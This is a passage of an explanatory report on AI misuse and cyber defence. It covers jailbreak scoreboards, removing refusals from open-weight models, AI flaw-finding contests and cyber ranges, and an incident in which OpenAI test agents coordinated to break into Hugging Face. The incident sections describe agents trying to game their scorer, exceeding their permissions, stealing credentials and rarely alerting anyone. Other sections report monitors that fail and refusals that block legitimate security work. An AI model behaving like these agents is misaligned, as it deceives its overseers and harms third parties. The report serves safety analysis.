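Tests with fixed attacks can also rank models wrongly. *Proprietary Problems*, from Cisco, which sells security products, compares single prompts with longer conversations in which the attacker could react to refusals. Attacks succeeded more often in the conversations, rising from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% against Claude Opus 4.5. But according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts yet had the lowest attack success rate of the 15 models in the conversations, about 8%.

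### A minimum standard, and other scoreboards

FAR.AI based a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on its attacks. The standard requires developers to have safeguards reasonable and up to date enough that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues claim that a model that fails lacks protection its competitors already use, but not that a model that passes is secure.

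That claim is well supported. Fable 5 and Sol resisted everything in the test, and so did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues attribute this resistance to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Progress can be uneven within a company. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the random search found more in total against Grok 4.5.

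The security company F5 runs its own tests, and its rankings partly agree with FAR.AI's. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) reports that in August Fable 5 entered its table at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later table, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third. That fits FAR.AI's view that weak safeguards can be fixed with known methods. But F5 uses different attacks, so its score can't show whether FAR.AI's attacks would still work on the newer Grok.

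*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader measure on 1 December from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company tests 56 models on five sets of requests, one of which checks whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It counts only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks.

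This index measures something that FAR.AI's test does not, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect result on that test. For example, when Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, its safety margin led the system to treat this as a biology question and hand it to a weaker model.

The index is an average, so it can hide one attack that nearly always works. FAR.AI's count is the better guide to misuse by someone determined, though the index is more useful to a business choosing a model for ordinary customers.

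Results also depend on the kind of attack. On the same day, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models privately for developers and publicly at its own expense, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding in 2.3% of cases when allowed up to 15 attempts. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. FAR.AI's finding about Gemini 3.1 Pro involved a different model and a different threat, so it is consistent with Google's good result here.

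### Switching to a weaker model

Someone whom one model refuses can take the same request to another. If a task needs a model of at least ability $k$, the cost that matters to the attacker is the lowest among the models that are good enough:

$$C(k) = \min_{i\,:\,a_i \ge k} c_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $c_i$ is the cost of breaking it. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, Anthropic could make Fable 5 ten times harder to break without changing $C(k)$ at all. Only better safeguards on Grok would raise it, and then only until some other model became the cheapest.

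People who plan attacks already use AI models from more than one company. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools. The count doesn't show how many of those people switched tools after a refusal.

A refusal protects much more when few other models could do the task than when many could. Anthropic relied on this in the dispute over Fable 5, when it argued that weaker models could do the same work. The Frontier Model Forum's scale also takes other models into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak has to beat alternatives that include other models with fewer safeguards.

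For the most advanced abilities, then, a strong refusal only delays an adversary until a less protected model catches up. Software companies, for example, can use that time to repair flaws.

Refusals also work better when every company has them. Someone who wanted help with biological weapons would have gained little by switching between these four models using FAR.AI's random attacks. The same might become true in other domains if companies agreed on which jailbreaks are urgent, but so far they don't. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported jailbreaks of similar severity to two developers, one treated the matter as top priority and the other replied that it was "not on our roadmap".

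Some attackers will give up or settle for something less harmful. FAR.AI also points out that trying one model after another gives security staff more chances to notice. This helps only if someone is watching and bans last. Gleave considers account bans weak for now, because attackers can get around them cheaply by buying resold accounts. He would require a minimum deposit from new customers, so that each banned account would cost the attacker money without anyone having to prove their identity.

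He also expects that if every American developer matched the best safeguards, misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

### When anyone can download the model

The strongest protections in FAR.AI's test, such as classifiers and account monitoring, depended on the developer's servers and do not come with downloaded model parameters. Even if the developer supplies a filter with the model, whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

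Developers also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak keeps working on those copies unless their users choose to replace them. With a closed model, the developer can block a jailbreak for every user at once by changing the safeguards.

Only the refusal training inside the parameters remains. With that training intact, some open-weight models behave well. Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The best performers were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi. But each attempt was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second try. Changing only the stated reason, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

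In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco and found weaknesses in all of them. Help Net Security reports that attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard.

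An attacker who has a model's parameters doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away. This takes very little data, as Qi and colleagues showed by retraining Llama 2, because the attacker only has to stop the model from refusing and doesn't have to teach it a new subject.

*Guardrails Under Test* reports that less than $200 of further training on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. Other methods need no training data. People have removed the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, and researchers have done it to Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The altered models circulate on the same public sites as the originals. Two of the 27 models Tech Against Terrorism tested had been altered in this way, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

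The process can also make a model worse at other things, and it becomes harder as models grow. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2, on 27 July 2026, but nobody outside the company has shown publicly whether the process works on it. K3 may not have much to remove, since its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws when the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the version on Moonshot's own servers. On average it reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. That gap roughly measures the extra capability that safeguards on closed models were still protecting in the summer of 2026.

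A model of that size won't run on a home computer, so most individuals can't run it themselves for now. But a company or criminal group with enough hardware could remove its safeguards and rent access to anyone. *Guardrails Under Test* therefore proposes extending legal duties to the firms that host open-weight models. That would bring back some filtering and record-keeping for people who use a law-abiding host, but not for those who choose one in a permissive country.

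### Attempts to make protection last

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described the best-known method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model, and then adjust the original so that the attack fails. In simplified form, they look for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

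$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is large if the attack brought back the harmful behaviour, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is large if the model has lost ordinary skills. They reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of retraining.

The average in that formula covers only the attacks that the developers thought to simulate. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attacker's training run could defeat the protection. In some cases, reordering the training data was enough. Nasr and colleagues later found the same failure in defences against jailbreaks, but it is harder to avoid here because the attacker controls every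 detail of the retraining.

A different approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated skills.

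Filtering is much harder to defeat, because the attacker has to teach the model a subject rather than undo a learned behavior. Someone with enough data and computing power could still do so. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was given to them, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects most against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and much less against an expert who already has the right papers and wants help applying them.

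These were also small models. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but the practice has not become standard. Gleave says this is because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. He estimates that FAR.AI could test such changes by training near-copies of Nvidia's open models, which would cost about $100,000 a run for a small model and $2 million for one with 120 billion parameters. A large developer could easily afford that. FAR.AI has also set aside $2 million in grants for research on open-weight safety.

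Gleave is also hopeful about steering dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. But according to *Guardrails Under Test*, no company that publishes open-weight models has yet convincingly shown that its refusals can't be stripped out. The commentary asks developers to try stripping their own models before publishing them, and estimates that a competent team could settle the question for a leading model in a few weeks. That seems a small delay, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

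Even perfect filtering of training data would do little to prevent cyberattacks. A developer can leave out most writing about dangerous biological viruses and still have a useful model, but the knowledge needed to write malicious software is mostly the knowledge needed to write any software. Gleave gives the example of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, which he says is not very different from an ordinary operating system driver. For this kind of misuse, he puts more hope in making software harder to attack.

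## AI systems that find and repair software flaws

AI systems can increasingly do what Gleave describes and make software harder to attack. An AI defender that repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Some optimists expect defenders like this to win. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Time magazine in 2024 that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. If he is right, it matters less that some AI systems will always be misused, as long as the best ones are used for defence.

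The usual objection, which long predates AI, is that defenders could have the better systems and still lose, because an attacker needs only one opening they failed to close.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe considered how this changes as both sides invest more, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argued that rising investment can favour the attacker at first and the defender later, and the search for software flaws is one of their examples. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$. The attacker can use the flaws that only the attacker has found, which on average number

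$$N\,p\,(1-p).$$

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. On average, the attacker finds 9 flaws that the defender misses when each side finds 10% of them, 25 when each finds half, and 9 when each finds 90%. Tools that improve both sides equally therefore hurt the defender until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

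The attacker still needs only one usable flaw, however, and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p(1-p))^N$. With 100 flaws, this is almost 100% when each side finds 90% of them, 63% when each finds 99%, and about 10% when each finds 99.9%. So the optimists and their critics could both be right at different levels of investment, but the defender has to find nearly every flaw before its advantage makes much difference.

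Two of the assumptions matter a lot. The first is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever uses it first. The second is that a defender who finds a flaw has also fixed it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest competition so far for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. It began in 2023, and a semifinal in 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven, which competed in the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the finalists' code and the official records. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team and others worked for the organiser, so their praise for the winner deserves some caution, but they are frank about what went wrong.

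The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs written in C or Java, including software used in health care and critical infrastructure. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not reproduce the answers from its training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

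All the teams looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Most also used language models to read the code, pick out suspicious places and write short programs to generate inputs that would reach them. The two methods complemented each other, since a model's failed attempt could still give the fuzzer a useful starting point.

A system confirmed a flaw by submitting an input that reliably made the program crash or misbehave. To repair it, a language model worked out the cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program and ran the crashing input again, usually along with the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again. The winning team, Team Atlanta, had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped once one produced a patch that passed.

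The organisers awarded points according to how much work each result would save a developer. A patch earned up to 6 points and a crashing input up to 2. Correctly judging an alert from another security tool earned up to 1. A team could also group the results that concerned one flaw, for between −7 and 7 points. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and wrong ones reduced the team's total for the task. If a share $r$ of submissions was accurate, the total was multiplied by

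$$1-(1-r)^4,$$

which takes off only 6% when half the submissions are wrong.

DARPA announced that the seven systems had together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That figure excludes the cost of two years of development by skilled teams. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, of which 11 had been patched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, of which 12 had been patched.

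These are good results, though many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 by itself, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in tasks that asked a system to check a recent change to the code, so the language models helped most when the task indicated where to look. That is encouraging for new code, which developers can check before they release it.

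Much of the gap in scores came from systems breaking down. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4. The systems in second and third place largely stopped scoring partway through, most likely because one project's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Owners who rely on an AI defender therefore have to worry about ordinary failures, such as a full disk.

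### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, together with inputs that triggered them. For 53 flaws, it produced patches that passed every automatic check, but two experts who read the patches rejected 20 of them. A simpler agent did worse, with 26 of 57 patches wrong.

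Some of the rejected patches suppressed the symptom, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch to an image library got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures, and a few patches introduced new bugs.

The best finalists made fewer such mistakes. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and about 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. One team got every patch right, but submitted few. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several crashing inputs, fuzz the program again after patching it, or have a model criticise the patch. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were correct, mainly because it submitted bursts of bad ones on one or two tasks, but it still came third.

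A mistake rate of one in six may be tolerable if a human reviews each patch, but it is more worrying if an adversary is studying the patches. Anyone can read the patches to an open-source program, and a patch shows roughly where the flaw was. If the repair is incomplete, publishing it can help an attacker find what remains of the flaw.

No one in the contest was looking for such mistakes to exploit. The organisers tested each patch against crashing inputs from all the teams, which is stricter than using only the patching team's own. But those inputs were made to find the original flaw, and no team could study a rival's patch and adapt its attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests have systems attack each other's patches.

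DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, was more adversarial. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the later contest's winning team, recounts that the 2016 challenge pitted machines against machines. However, its programs were simplified and ran on an artificial computer system. The later contest used realistic software but had no opponent. It also gave entrants the source code and ready-made test programs for feeding inputs to each project, and they didn't have to protect a live service.

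### How long a repair takes to reach users

The finalists found real flaws in under a week, but disclosure of those flaws began after the final in August 2025 and was still going on when Zhang and colleagues wrote about it in 2026. The organisers' partners report each flaw privately to the software's maintainers and keep the details secret until a fix is out or the standard 90 days have passed. Once a fix is out, users still have to install it.

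Anthropic met the same bottleneck on a larger scale. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work but kept it from the public. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, along with about 40 others that maintain important programs. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because human experts checked reports first to avoid flooding maintainers with bad ones.

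That count was early, when many reports had only just been sent or hadn't yet been checked. It still shows why finding flaws faster doesn't make users safer at the same rate. If a model finds ten times as many flaws and maintainers repair them at the old speed, most of the extra flaws stay open, and a list of them is valuable to a thief.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives security teams access to its cyber models and other tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the programme in August and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with looser restrictions, for vetted defenders. OpenAI wanted companies to prepare for autonomous cyberattacks. A few days earlier, it had delayed its next model, Astra, because of that model's hacking ability.

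OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a test of Astra under the looser restrictions of one tier of Daybreak. The test used 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During the test, the model found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. The same ability could have helped a defender get the flaws repaired or an attacker break into people's browsers.

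Both programmes depend on defenders getting a strong model before attackers do, and the time taken to repair flaws uses up part of that lead.

### When safeguards refuse the defenders

Most people who defend computers are in neither programme and use the generally available models. Axios reports that the leading models often refuse requests from many of these defenders. For example, Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 blocks a good deal of legitimate security work.

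A refusal rate that looks low for a single question can seriously disrupt a long job. The detector that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions. If a repair took 20 such questions and the errors were independent, the chance of finishing without a false alarm would be $0.933^{20}$, or about 25%. Real errors cluster, so some defenders would be blocked constantly while others had no trouble.

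Safeguards are also likely to block the creation of inputs that trigger a flaw, because such an input is the beginning of an attack. But it is also the best evidence that the flaw exists and the best test of a patch. In DARPA's contest, systems that judged security alerts mainly by asking a language model got 10 and 9 right out of 13. Two teams that answered only when they had a crashing input to match made no mistakes, though they judged fewer alerts. Three teams wrote some patches without a crashing input, but they considered these patches risky, so they limited their number and held them back.

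Vetting helps the defenders who pass it, but a large bank can prove who it is and wait for approval more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Vetted customers' accounts are also more attractive to steal because they have fewer restrictions. But refusing everyone puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a criminal can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, while a company that follows its supplier's rules is limited to what the supplier allows.

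### The Zero Energy range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

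AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate sections for corporate, management and research computers. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the models to find. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the Windows computers in the research section.

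| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is too few to show that it would always succeed but makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. Sol's failure is just as informative, because Sol had completed an easier AISI range in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

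The test conditions helped the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. A mistake in the range's setup also gave them access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise" and plans to test starts both outside and inside the network in the next version.

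Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists further limits. The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

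Some of these differences make real networks easier to attack, since real networks have old machines, forgotten accounts and employees who make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the test range might be more secure than many real company networks. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He also said that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or get past a capable security team.

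The test is strong evidence that careful design and automatic protection no longer stop a model like this once it has a foothold in a network, but it provides almost no evidence about networks where someone responds to the attack.

#### What a security team would add

An attacker may need only one flaw to break into a network, but once inside a monitored network they have to avoid every alarm, because a single one may be enough for the defender. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is then $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%.

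Some evidence suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compared Astra with Sol on short exercises. Astra's average success rate was higher than Sol's on finding and exploiting flaws (100% against 85%), but almost the same on evading detection (52% against 51%). Irregular also saw no successful attacks on its fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result on Zero Energy, because the targets were different, but it is a reason not to treat "hardened" as a fixed standard.

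However, an attacker can afford many failures at these prices. If each attempt cost $168 and 19% went unnoticed, an attacker who tried one company after another would pay under $900 on average for each undetected break-in. Both numbers come from artificial cases, and a real attacker would have other costs, such as gaining initial access, but the price of running the model would deter hardly anyone.

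Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports Haigh's view that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they also react in time. The median time for a run fell from almost two days to under sixteen hours between two OpenAI models released within three months of each other. The fastest run could be completed in one night, when many companies have nobody on duty.

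Haigh advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours rather than days and to monitor them continuously. He expects open-weight models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found them four to six months behind the leading models. But AISI had warned that it could not predict from its measurements up to February 2026 whether open-weight models would repeat the larger jumps that came afterwards.

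Zero Energy can also support LeCun's side. The models found a way through a network with a setup mistake that its expert reviewers had missed. A company could run the same kind of attack on itself every week for about $8,700 a year at the median price, and fix the flaws it found. It would need permission to use a model with its cyber safeguards off, and staff who could make the repairs before the next run.

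### Putting an AI system on each side

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test in which AI attackers and AI defenders responded to each other, unlike in DARPA's contest or Zero Energy. AI agents entered 23 contests in which each side had to break into its opponent's machine while protecting its own. The defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases, and the attacking agents got a first foothold in 28.3%.

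The defence's apparent advantage depends on how success is defined. The defenders patched a flaw and kept their services running in only 23.9% of cases, and did both while keeping out every intrusion in 15.2%. By either of these stricter measures, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant.

The test was small and the agents used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about Astra. The drop from 54% to 24% is more useful because it was caused by the defenders' repairs interfering with the services they were protecting. An attacker may therefore be able to do damage without breaking in, by provoking a defender into hasty repairs.

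## The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

In a real attack in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the break-in. No person ordered the attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw, and had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

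Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received free use of its models but no other compensation. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details from their text.

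The trouble began with tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

Many of these agents were looking for a way to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to get private data that might show how the scoring worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

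### How long it took to notice

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
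| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents extract the first data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, with the attacker unknown |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the tests, five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
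| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms in time, but the people who received them did not stop the agents permanently. By 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

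Even the alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the break-in, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

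Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Its detection system uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security data, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. Even so, about two days passed between the first theft of data and the lockout. In under 13 hours of that time, the agents went from running commands on one machine to holding administrator-level access in several parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

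The defence was also lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every major coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. By the lockout on 13 July, the attack was therefore much smaller than it had been a day earlier. The attack took place over a weekend, and slow alerts may have delayed Hugging Face's response. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

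### AI tools in the investigation

After the lockout, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off its cyber classifiers for them. A company in the middle of an attack can't count on its supplier to do this, so Hugging Face advises others to have a vetted model of their own ready beforehand.

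OpenAI argues the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented or exposed much of this. In its later experiments, the standard instructions and software around those products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

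These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested its own safeguards afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The agents in the recorded runs also could not adapt to the safeguards, and OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which no one did on 27 June.

### Two ways an AI defender can fail

Hugging Face's experience is mainly evidence about whether an AI defender can stop an attacking AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether an attacker can make the defender switch sides, deceive it or persuade it not to act. A defender can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose one monitor recognises 99% of attacks but attackers can make it switch sides half the time, while another recognises only 70% but can't be made to switch sides. The first stops about half of all attacks and the second stops 70%. A more capable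 model may recognise more attacks and still be just as easy to manipulate.

#### Reading what the attacker wrote

An AI defender has to read logs, files and messages that the attacker may have written, and any of these could contain a prompt injection. Hugging Face reports decoys in its logs but no attempt to give its AI agents instructions.

The measurements come mostly from agents doing office work, and range from the high attack success rates in Nasr and colleagues' work to Gray Swan's very low one for Gemini 4 Argon. How well those rates carry over to security work is conjecture. Logs contain less ordinary prose than emails do, which might help, but an attacker can write a great many log entries. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that one published system for supervising agents relies on an AI auditor that an attacker can manipulate through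 what it reads.

Something close to injection also happened among OpenAI's agents. They received requests and assignments from each other on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have treated these as instructions. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that 25 did so partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Many of the agents had gone looking for help, so the example is not a clean one, but it shows text from an unapproved source drawing agents away from the task their owner had set.

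#### The same model on both sides

When an AI defender and an AI attacker come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes. The METR investigation faced this risk because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts from copies of Sol and from a research model made by the same company. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, and the analysis used about $400,000 worth of free credits.

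Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless description. Sol's review did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to check the review, suggested that it had overstated the problem, partly because the other attackers had approved the change.

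In this case, one AI's check on another failed, but that doesn't prove that the similarity between the two models caused the failure. Nobody repeated the analysis with a model from another company, which might have been misled just as easily. Yang's test of paired AI judges is still the best measured evidence of shared mistakes.

The attacking agents also shared a mistake. They could work out the correct answers to their tasks early on, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check they imagined, and that effort led to the break-in. Having more copies of a model did not correct the error, but the agents had read the same paper about the test and were reading each other's messages, so it is impossible to say how many would have made the same mistake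 alone.

#### Agents that cooperate instead of checking

Some safety plans rely on one AI system to report another. An automated search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from agents at OpenAI found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them went on to do it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, though many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

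If each of 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been

$$0.99^{1200} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their decisions were strongly linked. Both are bad news for anyone hoping that a large group of similar agents will contain a whistleblower.

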